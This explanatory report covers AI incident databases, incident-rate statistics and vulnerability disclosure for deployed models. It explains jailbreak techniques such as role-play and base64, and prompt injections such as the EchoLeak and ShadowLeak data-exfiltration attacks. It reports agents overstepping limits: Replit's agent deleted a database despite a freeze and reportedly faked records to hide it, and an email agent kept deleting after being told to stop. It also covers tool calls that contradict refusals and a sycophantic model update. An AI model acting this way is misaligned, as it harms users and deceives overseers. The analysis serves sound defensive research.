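# Incidents and Outside Discovery of Flaws in Deployed AI Models

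## What counts as an incident or a vulnerability in a deployed AI model?

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model on which developers build many products. One model may answer questions in a chat service, summarise documents in an office suite and write code in a programming tool. It may also work as an agent, taking actions through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. Such products have given people dangerous advice and exposed private data. Two public collections record these events. The AI Incident Database is a crowdsourced archive that opened in 2020, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Researchers inside and outside the companies that make the models also look for weaknesses before anyone is harmed.

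### From the model to the user

In a hypothetical but ordinary email assistant, one company trains the foundation model, and another builds an application around it and connects the application to customers' mailboxes. An office worker asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail and answer anything urgent. The application combines its standing instructions (the system prompt), the worker's request and the text of the new messages into a single block of text, the prompt. The model returns more text. The application shows some of it on the screen and treats the rest as commands to search the mailbox or send a reply. It feeds the results back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

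Things can go wrong at every point in this chain. The model may invent a deadline that appears in no message. It may also have a defect from training. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes how attackers can teach a model to misbehave when a particular trigger phrase appears, by planting text on websites that developers scrape for training data. The application's builder may have let the assistant send mail when it only needed to read it, or may run the model's output as a command without checking it. Strangers can put anything they like in the inbox. The worker can act on a false summary or use the assistant to write fraudulent messages.

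A weakness in a model can affect every product built on it, and each product adds risks of its own, such as those from access to a company's files. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones, so a report to a single company may leave others exposed.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

The OECD's main distinction is between actual and potential harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's physical or mental health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property (including money), communities or the environment.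 An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Near misses, where harm could have followed but did not, count as hazards.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident differently, as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. To decide whether a system is implicated, editors ask if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. In a near harm, the system helped set off a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, but something independent of the system stopped it. It is a near harm if a robot lurches about until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

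The database has a separate category, the issue, for harms that have yet to occur or come to light. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that submissions had built up in the review queue because they described a risk but no event in which it had caused harm.

For the email assistant the two schemes would sort events roughly as follows.

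| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends the payroll file to a stranger | Incident | Incident |
| It is about to send the file, and a colleague who happens to look cancels the message | Incident (near harm) | Hazard (near miss) |
| It tries to send the file, and the product's own filter blocks the message | Usually not an incident | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
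| A researcher shows on a test account that a stranger could make it send files | Issue | Hazard |
| It gets a meeting time wrong in a summary that nobody uses | Issue or plain product error | Neither, unless harm was plausible |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports no consensus on the definition of an incident as of July 2025, and uses one that covers both harm and near misses. This broader definition is more useful for studying prevention, because a leak that someone stopped by luck has the same causes as one that nobody stopped. An incident is therefore an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. A danger that has not yet led to such an event is better called a hazard.

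### Safety, security and flaws without victims

If a distressed user asks a chatbot for help and it encourages him to hurt himself, that is a safety incident, because the product answered badly without anyone attacking it. If a criminal manipulates an email assistant into forwarding him its owner's mailbox, that is a security incident, because an adversary has turned the system against its owner. The boundary is not always clear, and Atherton and McGregor treat their three categories, misuse, failure and security, as overlapping ways of looking at an event. A fraudster who clones a voice commits misuse even if the cloning tool works as designed. A legal drafting tool that invents a precedent has failed, and the incident occurs when a lawyer files the document in court.

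Many incidents stem from a flaw, meaning any reproducible weakness in an AI system that could lead to harm. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit to break the system's security. The chatbot's tendency to go along with despair is a serious flaw but not a vulnerability, and this distinction affects who hears about it. Longpre and Appel observe that developers who accept outside reports about their AI systems often limit them to security problems. Longpre and Appel argue for including safety flaws too.

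A flaw can also exist for years without causing an incident. The database's editors therefore presume that a laboratory demonstration of an attack is not an incident unless the attack harmed, or nearly harmed, someone outside the laboratory. Some safety tests still end up in the database. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched it for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Three of the twelve matching entries for 2025 were reports of safety tests.

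### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

People confuse the names of two attacks that appear constantly in work on deployed models, prompt injection and jailbreaking. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI security, complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. The two differ in who is attacking whom.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get past restrictions the developer or the application's builder placed on the model. For example, a user might ask the email assistant to write a convincing phishing email to steal passwords. If the assistant refuses, the user might ask it to play a character who has no rules, or write the request in an encoding the model can decode, such as base64.

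NIST gives two explanations for why such tricks work. One is competing objectives, where the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse, and the attacker words the request so that the model complies. The other is mismatched generalisation, where the model learned to understand base64 or a little-used language but its safety training contained few examples of either. A universal jailbreak is much more serious than one that works for a single request, because it unblocks a wide range of forbidden behaviours with one technique.

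In a prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider and the user is usually the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the model follows them against the user's interest. For example, a worker might make a routine request for a summary of her inbox, where one message contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find recent invoices and forward them to an outside address. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate for interview.

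NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and uses "direct prompt injection" when the user overrides the application's instructions, which explains some of the confusion between prompt injection and jailbreaking. The two attacks can also combine, as when hidden text in an email contains a jailbreak.

### Why neither is an ordinary software bug

The title of David C's post refers to an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases, and the attacker types database commands into a web form field meant for, say, a surname. The well-known remedy is a parameterised query, in which the programmer sets the command in advance so that the database can never run what a visitor types as an instruction. Programmers can therefore remove the vulnerability by correcting the faulty line of code.

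A language model has no equivalent place to make the correction. It takes in the system prompt, the worker's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Nothing in that process marks which parts are instructions and which are only content. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes how developers now try to teach models the difference by training them to rank instructions by source, so that a user's request outranks text returned by a tool. But attackers can make their text look as if it came from a more trusted source. Filters that block known phrases also offer little protection, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

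The behaviour is also probabilistic. Products usually pick each token partly at random from the model's predictions, so the same malicious email may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Longpre and Appel therefore want reports of bad outputs to state how often the output appears for the relevant prompts.

A partial fix is hard to judge because its effect depends on how many times an attacker tries. If an attack succeeds with probability *q* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Suppose a fix cuts *q* from 10% to 1%. Over ten tries, the attacker's chance falls from about 65% to just under 10%, but over a hundred tries it is still about 63% after the fix. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures. But repeated failures also leave traces, and David C recommends that companies log failed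 tool calls to catch an attack early.

He concludes that nobody may ever fully cure prompt injection the way programmers cured SQL injection. He bases this on how present models work, which doesn't prove that a cure is impossible. The application's builder can still do a lot to limit the risk. He favours giving a model that handles text from some party no more privileges than that party has. An assistant would then have no access to the tool that forwards files while it is reading a stranger's email. This would make it less convenient for the worker, who wanted it to answer urgent mail as well. The application around the model is still conventional software, and its builder can patch its bugs in the usual way.

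Because a fix may be partial, companies and outsiders rely on four means of managing the danger:

- Internal safeguards are the developer's own protections, such as training the model to refuse and running safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests or outputs and block dangerous ones.
- In outside red-teaming, people from beyond the company deliberately try to make the system fail before an adversary does.
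- A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope.
- Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately first and publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay, ideally under a safe harbour, the company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith.

### From recorded incidents to the incident rate

To judge whether any of this works, one would like to know how often things go wrong. Incident databases cannot answer that directly. Mengesha and colleagues, and likewise Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, separate three factors that a raw count mixes together. Written as an identity:

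recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × probability that an incident is noticed and recorded

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, which might be counted in conversations, users or agent tasks. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. The share of incidents that get reported depends on things that have little to do with the technology, such as press interest or a new legal duty to report. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws its entries from news articles, so it misses events that no journalist covers.

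Here is an invented case for the email assistant.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (tasks) | 100 million | 200 million | doubles |
| Incident rate | 2 per million tasks | 1 per million tasks | halves |
| Incidents that occur | 200 | 200 | none |
| Probability of recording | 5% | 10% | doubles |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 20 | doubles |

The number of recorded incidents doubles, the number of people harmed stays the same, and the risk per task halves. Other changes could also have put 20 incidents in the database. If use had quadrupled to 400 million tasks while the probability of recording stayed at 5%, there would have been 400 incidents, 20 of them recorded. If neither use nor the probability of recording had changed, the rate of incidents per task would have doubled. A person deciding whether to switch the assistant on cares mostly about this rate, while a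 regulator also has to care about the total number of incidents.

The identity is useful only if its units are well defined. Mengesha and colleagues give analysts a template for specifying the subjects, the opportunity for harm, and the number of events per period. For chatbots and self-harm, they count as exposure only conversations in which American users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Dividing by all conversations would give a far lower rate for the same harm. The identity also assumes that each record stands for one real event. But the AI Incident Database collects allegations without adjudicating them all, and a single entry may cover many cases. Those twelve entries for 2025 stood for between 10,014 and 110,025 instances.

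The figures for self-driving cars are unusually good because companies testing them on California's public roads must report collisions, and the state has records of the miles driven. For most AI products, nobody outside the company knows how much people use them, so analysts have to estimate usage from surveys and other partial sources or ask experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than two orders of magnitude, Mengesha and colleagues advise giving no estimate.

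## How does building a model into a product create new ways to fail?

Building a model into a product changes two terms of that identity. Exposure rises because people now encounter the model in their inbox, spreadsheet or code editor without opening a chat window. The incident rate can also change, because the product gives the model new material to read, tools to act with and other companies' software to depend on. Most of these additions create new ways for harm to occur, though a well-designed product can also prevent some harms that a plain chat window allows.

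### An assistant that reads strangers' mail

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and the rest of Microsoft's office suite. In June 2025 the security startup Aim Security published a flaw in it, which it named EchoLeak. A stranger could have made Copilot hand over a company's private data by sending a single email. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) calls this the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, because the victim would not have had to click anything or interact with the message.

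The attack required three of Copilot's abilities, each useful to an office worker: reading text from outsiders, searching the user's private files, and sending information out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the attack combined them. The attacker sent an email containing instructions for Copilot. Copilot followed them, retrieved data unrelated to the email, and encoded it in a request that the attacker could observe.

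Aim Labs, which found the flaw, says in *EchoLeak* that the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the whole chat history, any files fetched from Microsoft Graph (the service that connects Copilot to a company's data) and preloaded details such as names. SC Media lists Outlook email, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats as possible sources of the data. The attacker needed no account at the company. Copilot already had its user's access, so restricting users to their own files could not by itself stop the leak.

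Aim's researchers spent about three months studying how Copilot worked and found the flaw in January 2025. They told Microsoft, which attempted a fix in April and discovered further problems in May. Aim withheld its findings until the repair was complete, five months after the discovery. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was a very long time to fix such a flaw, and that it took so long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of problem to them. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

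GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the flaw's entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. It lists two severity scores out of ten, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Both judged that the attack worked over a network, required no privileges or user action, and seriously compromised confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher because it also counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk that an attacker could alter data.

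The entry lists no exploitation, and Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. EchoLeak was therefore a serious vulnerability and a hazard, but there is no sign that it became an incident. Aim adds that most organisations using Copilot were probably at risk under the default settings. Aim has a reason to stress the danger because it sells protection against such flaws, and Microsoft has a reason to play it down.

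A second company's product had a similar weakness. ChatGPT Deep Research is an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports, and users can connect it to their Gmail accounts. Through a flaw known as ShadowLeak, an email with instructions hidden from view could make the agent find sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker by including them in a web address it visited. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of it on its own network. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, again with no evidence of victims. That two vendors made the same mistake within months suggests that the problem lies more in the combination of abilities than in any one coding error.

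### When a wrong answer becomes a wrong action

A programmer can ignore a chatbot's suggestion to delete a database, but a coding agent with write access can delete it without the programmer acting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, describes a July 2025 case involving the coding agent of Replit, a company whose product writes and runs software for users. A user had told the agent to freeze all changes, but it deleted a production database and, in the report's words, faked about 4,000 records "to cover it".

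Trout and colleagues classify this as an alignment failure, in which the agent pursued something other than what its user wanted. Outsiders cannot easily establish whether the agent was hiding anything. The deletion is easier to explain, because the agent had permission to delete and the freeze was only an instruction in a prompt, which evidently nothing in the software enforced.

Researchers compare the same model with and without tools to measure how often tools make it less safe, which a single dramatic case can't show. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and ran them on five open-weight models (models anyone can download). Each harmful request came in three versions: a plain chat message, a message to a model equipped with tools, and a more forceful message to the same equipped model. The tools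 could take actions such as wiring money, retrieving a patient's record or changing a student's grade. Simple programs checked each tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as asking for protected health data or leaving out a required approval.

The main measure is the share of requests the model refused in chat that led to a forbidden tool call when it had tools. Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, but made a forbidden call for about 150 of those 289 in the ordinary tool version.

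| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, forbidden call with tools | Same, neutral instructions | Same, with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

The last two columns show results under two kinds of system prompt. Safety reminders helped every model, but Mistral only slightly. Command R's figures are low mainly because it rarely called tools. It called one on just 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden.

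Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models by measuring the "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. In four of the five models this activity was weaker when tools were present, and in all five weaker activity predicted a forbidden call. Restoring the activity to its level in chat eliminated between 13% and 90% of the forbidden calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model stopped calling tools rather than making safer calls. The weakened activity therefore explains at most part of the gap.

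Some of the gap may also come from wording. The prompts in a set shared an intent, but the tool versions named particular tools and the chat versions mentioned none. The models are also much weaker than the best ones available in October 2026.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) avoided the wording problem by keeping the prompts the same. Its simulated bank limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a payment to get around the limit. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B each received 50 prompts in each of five kinds of situation, first without tools and then with them, for 1,500 runs in all. In one example, the model was told to move $2,000 as "an internal correction". It refused when it had no tools, citing the limit, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had them.

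Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the policy. With tools, it broke or tried to break the limit in 85% of the ambiguous situations and 63% of the baseline ones. Mistral did so in 76% of the ambiguous situations and none of the baseline ones. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but the detailed results show that Mistral gave advice that broke the policy in up to 18% of cases. In the emergency scenarios, Mistral's rate was 18% both with and without tools, so tools do not always increase violations. The experiment also compares advice without tools to actions with them, because a model without tools cannot transfer money.

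A model can refuse a harmful request in its text while carrying it out through a tool call. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models and found cases of this in every one. They counted 219 cases even when the system prompt stressed safety. Someone who read only the chat transcript would have thought the model had behaved well.

The effect also appears with tools that don't move money or data. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models that read images are worse at refusing dangerous requests when they use tools such as zooming. Looking things up may also have an effect, since *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) cites earlier work in which web pages weakened a model's safeguards even though nobody had written them as an attack. Together, the paired studies make a good case that a model's refusals in chat are a poor guide to what it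 will do with tools. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect is in a commercial product, which adds its own filters and permission checks.

### Connectors and other people's code

A company that wants its assistant to read the sales database and book meetings usually installs connectors, plug-ins and packages from other firms rather than writing all the software itself. Many products use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from the AI developer Anthropic for connecting assistants to other applications. A connector can return text that the model then reads, which gives attackers another way to insert instructions. It may also hold passwords or access tokens for the systems it connects to. When the supplier changes the connector, the assistant's behaviour can change even if no one at the company has altered anything.

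A supplier's mistake can affect every product built on its platform. Trout and colleagues describe a vulnerability in Agentforce, the platform on which customers of the business software firm Salesforce build AI agents. The vulnerability affected every Agentforce agent and could have leaked sensitive customer records. A business could have written careful instructions for its own agent and still been exposed, because the flaw was in the platform. Trout and colleagues also point to a family of attacks on AI tools for software developers.

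Flaws in a product's ordinary software can also give an attacker control over the model. Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform, has more than 40,000 users. According to Trout and colleagues, an autonomous agent found a flaw in Lilli and within two hours could read and change its database, which included the system prompts. An attacker could therefore have rewritten the instructions for everyone's assistant without jailbreaking the model.

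The Agentforce flaw came from a mistake by the supplier, and no attacker had taken over the supplier. Trout and colleagues note that security researchers found most of the documented vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them at scale. Still, an attacker who took over a popular connector would have the same reach as the Agentforce flaw and could choose when to attack.

### Memory and long conversations

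The paired experiments mostly test how a model handles a single request. In real use, a conversation can run to dozens of messages, and the model bases each reply on all the earlier text, including its own replies. If it made a small concession early on, that becomes part of the pattern it continues. As the conversation grows, the developer's instructions make up a smaller share of what the model reads. A memory feature carries some of this material into later conversations, so a false statement or a planted instruction can outlast the chat where it first appeared.

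Microsoft's Bing Chat gave an early example in 2023. Users persuaded the chatbot to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results on social media. According to Trout and colleagues, Bing Chat's web search then began to bring those posts into other people's conversations as context, which made the persona easier to bring out. Information from one user's conversation could thus reach another's through the web. Testing the model before launch could not have caught this because the posts did not exist yet.

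The Bing case is an anecdote about an apparent feedback loop, and it doesn't measure how quickly safeguards weaken during a conversation. Measuring that would require making the same harmful request after conversations of different lengths. Gupta and colleagues deliberately left memory and planning out of their set-up, so their figures exclude this effect. Agents also run for much longer than any such test. Trout and colleagues mention agents that talked and worked with one another for at least nine days without human oversight, and note that such agents have also formed echo chambers that reinforced flawed reasoning. The mechanism is plausible and there is a strong case for testing it, but how much a long conversation adds to the risk is still unknown.

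### Many products, few models

When a developer changes a model, every product that uses that version may change with it, so a product can fail without an attacker. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main models, that made it more flattering and agreeable for a great many people at once. OpenAI withdrew the update a week later, after many people complained that the model was sycophantic and, for instance, reinforced users' delusions.

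Trout and colleagues state that over 80% of deployments depend on three foundation model providers, but their source estimates shares of spending, not deployments. That source is *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a December 2025 report from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which is an investor in Anthropic. It estimates that 40% of businesses' spending on access to models goes to Anthropic, 27% to OpenAI and 21% to Google, or 88% together. The estimates are based on a survey of 495 American decision-makers, weighted by the scale of their use and checked against published finances. Because the shares measure spending, a company with one very expensive coding tool can count for more than several with cheap chatbots.

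The estimate also varies between surveys. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (July 2025) put the same three firms at 77%. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from another investment firm, a16z, puts OpenAI alone at about 56% of spending, roughly double Menlo's figure for OpenAI. Trout and colleagues themselves say that nobody systematically tracks the percentage of deployed agents that rely on the same three providers. The surveys support the claim that a few firms dominate business spending on models, but the 80% figure does not measure those firms' share of products.

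Trout and colleagues see two factors that reduce the danger. Each provider offers several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. A backup helps most when the main model goes offline, because the application can detect the outage. It helps less when the model keeps answering but its answers get worse unnoticed, and it doesn't help if the same attack works on every provider's models. Trout and colleagues report that so far such attacks have appeared only in research demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss.

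Running one shared system for many customers also speeds up repairs. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for all its customers through its own servers. If each company had run its own copy of Copilot, some copies might still be unpatched.

### Rare failures at scale

The formula for an attacker's repeated tries, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the chance of at least one failure in everyday use, where *p* is the chance that a product fails on one task and *n* is the number of independent tasks. The expected number of failures is *n* × *p*. If *p* is 0.1%, the product fails on average once in every thousand tasks.

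| Tasks | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

If a product fails once in every thousand tasks on average, a tester who tries it a hundred times will probably see nothing wrong, and one who tries it a thousand times still has a 37% chance of missing the problem. A company whose staff run 10,000 tasks a week should expect about ten failures a week. The people responsible for the product then have to plan for failures as a routine event, even though the risk per task has not increased.

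The rules of a bug bounty also affect which failures a developer hears about. OpenAI's (2026) Safety Bug Bounty accepts attacks that hijack a user's agent through someone else's text only if they work at least 50% of the time. This threshold keeps out flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works once in a thousand tries, even though an attacker who sends 10,000 emails could expect ten successes.

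Real tasks are rarely independent, however. A supplier's model might work perfectly on 99 days out of 100 but have a fault on the remaining day that spoils one task in ten. Its average failure rate is also 0.1%. A company that runs 10,000 tasks a day then has only about a 1% chance of any failure on a given day, compared with near certainty if failures were independent, but on the bad day about a thousand tasks will fail. The expected number of failures is still ten a day, because averages add up whether or not the events are linked. But the failures now cluster, and a thousand in one day can cause kinds of damage that ten a day would not.

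A shared model affects this arithmetic because its failures are not independent of each other. Nor are failures within a long conversation, where one bad reply makes the next more likely. The first few failures can also make later ones less likely, if the developer notices them and fixes the cause.

### How integration can make a model safer

A worker with only a chat window can copy a model's faulty command and run it on her own computer with all her permissions. Nothing checks the command, and her employer may have no record of where it came from. A product that does the same job can limit what the model can do. So when judging safety, it is often more useful to compare two ways of doing the same work than to compare a model that only produces text with one that takes actions.

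Many business products limit what the model can do. In late 2025 Tully and colleagues judged that only 16% of large companies' deployments, and 27% of startups', were true agents that plan, act, observe the results and adapt. Most deployments followed a fixed sequence of steps or sorted requests into preset routes. In such a product, a model might label each incoming complaint as urgent or routine, and ordinary code would do the rest. A malicious complaint could cause the model to choose the wrong label, but it couldn't make the model forward the mailbox, because the model has no tool for sending mail.

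Permissions can also remove one of the three abilities behind EchoLeak. Aim notes that companies could set Copilot to ignore outside emails, though it then could not help with them. In the Replit case, an agent without permission to delete the live database could have misunderstood its instructions just as badly and still done far less damage. Such limits have to match the harm they are meant to prevent. In the simulated bank, a check on the size of each transfer would stop a payment of $2,000 but let through two payments of $1,000, so the software would also need to check the total.

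Such limits contain a model's behaviour without improving it. Cartagena and Teixeira found that restrictions enforced while the agent was running reduced information leaks in all six models, but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls. Those attempts can still succeed if a restriction has a gap. Yu and colleagues therefore argue that testers should count blocked attempts as well as completed violations.

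Product design can also change whether a model attempts a harmful task. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 as agents, first in a basic set-up, where neither ever refused a harmful task. The researchers then added a separate step for reasoning about safety and made refusal one of the actions the agent could choose. Both models refused more than 90% of harmful tasks in the new set-up, and GPT-4o's harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07. GPT-4o still completed 93% of the harmless tasks, and GPT-5 completed 99%. The experiment compared two kinds of agent and had no chat version of the same model as a baseline. But it suggests that some of the danger in the paired studies comes from how developers build the agent around the model, which they can change without waiting for a better model.

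Human approval works best for actions that are rare, visible and easy to judge, such as deleting a live database. EchoLeak's victims had no such action to approve, because the leak took place inside what looked like ordinary help from an assistant. Copilot could have asked before every outside request, but a person who has to approve dozens of them a day will soon stop reading them. Logs let someone find a leak like this afterwards and work out what it exposed, but they have to cover the place the data leaves from. In ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so a log kept on the victim's own network could have missed it.

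## Are incidents becoming more frequent, or is there only more use?

Recorded incidents are increasing, as one would expect when companies give models mailboxes to read and tools to act with. The AI Incident Database lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. But far more people were also using the products. ChatGPT grew from about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to about 850 million that December, according to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues. That growth alone could explain the extra incidents, as could a change in how hard people were looking for them.

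### What the databases count

The OECD's monitor holds about ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database because software gathers them from news feeds, while human editors check the database's entries. In the first half of 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the database, against 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. By mid-September, the OECD listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards combined. The monitor's monthly totals have risen too, but the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share doesn't measure incidents per use, since it would also fall if newspapers printed more stories about other AI topics, such as companies' stock prices.

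The monitor's method can exaggerate a rise in incidents. Its software groups articles about the same event within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit or a retrospective months later can become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

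The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but its count depends on what its contributors and editors choose to work on. Daniel Atherton, who co-wrote its editorial guide, posts a list of new entries every few months. The table combines Atherton's (2025) *AI Incident Roundup* for February and March 2025, the editions for April and May and for August to October, and three more that run to July 2026.

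| Period | New entries | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2025 | almost 100 | just under 50 |
| April–May 2025 | over 80 | just over 40 |
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 |

The editors added entries about as fast in early 2025 as in the summer of 2026. The jump to 148 entries is partly due to searches for older cases, according to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*. Reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo led him to search the local press and work backwards through earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, more than a third of the increase over the 108 entries of November to January. He also worked through older chatbot cases, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Several incidents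 with AI agents from late July missed the cut-off and will appear in the next edition.

Other batches also contain old events. Atherton's edition for November to January includes an Indian election deepfake from 2020, and the AI Incident Database (2026) includes a manipulated video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić from 2023. Any count of incidents that occurred in a given year is therefore provisional.

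Readers can easily mistake an editor's impression of a batch of incidents for a measurement. The November-to-January post said that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later the *Guardian* ran a story on deepfake fraud whose headline called the blog post a study.

The database's growth may also be limited by how many events a small group of people can find and check each month. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the 5,866 submissions it had received, and most of those who described their methods had come across an article and passed it on. If incidents multiplied tenfold, the database would probably not grow tenfold.

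Most of the entries have little to do with models inside office software or coding tools. Atherton sorted the 148 entries from May to July into themes. Scams and impersonation account for 27, political influence operations for 25, and vehicles, robots and other physical systems for 18. Only 11 fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of those involve criminals who used AI as a tool. The rest of that group includes failures that integration makes possible. A Meta support bot reportedly helped people take over well-known Instagram accounts, and an email agent reportedly tried to delete the messages of a Meta executive who had told it to stop. Someone also reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens. Eleven entries in three months are too few to show a trend.

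### Dividing incidents by use

Cristian Trout and colleagues wanted a measure for AI like road deaths per mile driven. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI agents, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers such as QBE, Generali and Aon. These companies could gain from either result, because a falling incident rate makes AI look worth insuring and an alarming one makes customers want cover.

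No public source gives a total for either incidents or use, so Trout and colleagues built an index of each. They set every data series to 1 in 2023 and averaged the series to see how far incidents and use had grown by 2025. The incident index has four series:

- entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI;
- lawsuits about such systems, of which they found 173 filed from 2023 to 2025 in a George Washington University database;
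- an OpenAI series, which averages the notices it received under the EU's Digital Services Act, the moderation actions it took on its own initiative, and its reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American body that collects reports of child sexual abuse material;
- an Anthropic series, which averages account bans and reports to NCMEC.

The usage index combines Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed by models, and business spending on API access (which lets businesses call a model from their own software). Spending counts twice to balance the other four measures, which mostly reflect consumer use.

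From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose 3.77-fold and the usage index rose 19.26-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell to 19.6% of its 2023 level. Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation leaving out each of the nine series in turn, and then each possible pair. The ratio fell in 44 of these 45 versions. When they left out only one series, it ended between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level.

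The exception is the version that leaves out the incident database and the lawsuits, in which the incident index rises 145.8-fold. Trout and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the data, and they are probably right. But it is also the only version that takes all its incidents from company records, so the tests do not show that those records would support the same conclusion. The 45 versions also reuse the same nine series, so they are not 45 separate confirmations. If every public source misses a growing share of incidents, leaving out one or two will not reveal the problem.

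The published index values also do not match the plain averages that the method describes. Four series that average 3.77 add up to 15.08. Without the incident database the average is 5.94, so the other three add up to 17.82, which is more than the total for all four. The usage index has the same problem. Missing data for 2023 probably explain the mismatch. OpenAI's figures under the Digital Services Act begin in 2024, and for 2023 Anthropic has no figures on bans and zero reports to NCMEC, so these series have no usable 2023 value to divide by. The gaps must have been handled in some way other than plain averaging, so the figure of 19.6% is less exact than it looks.

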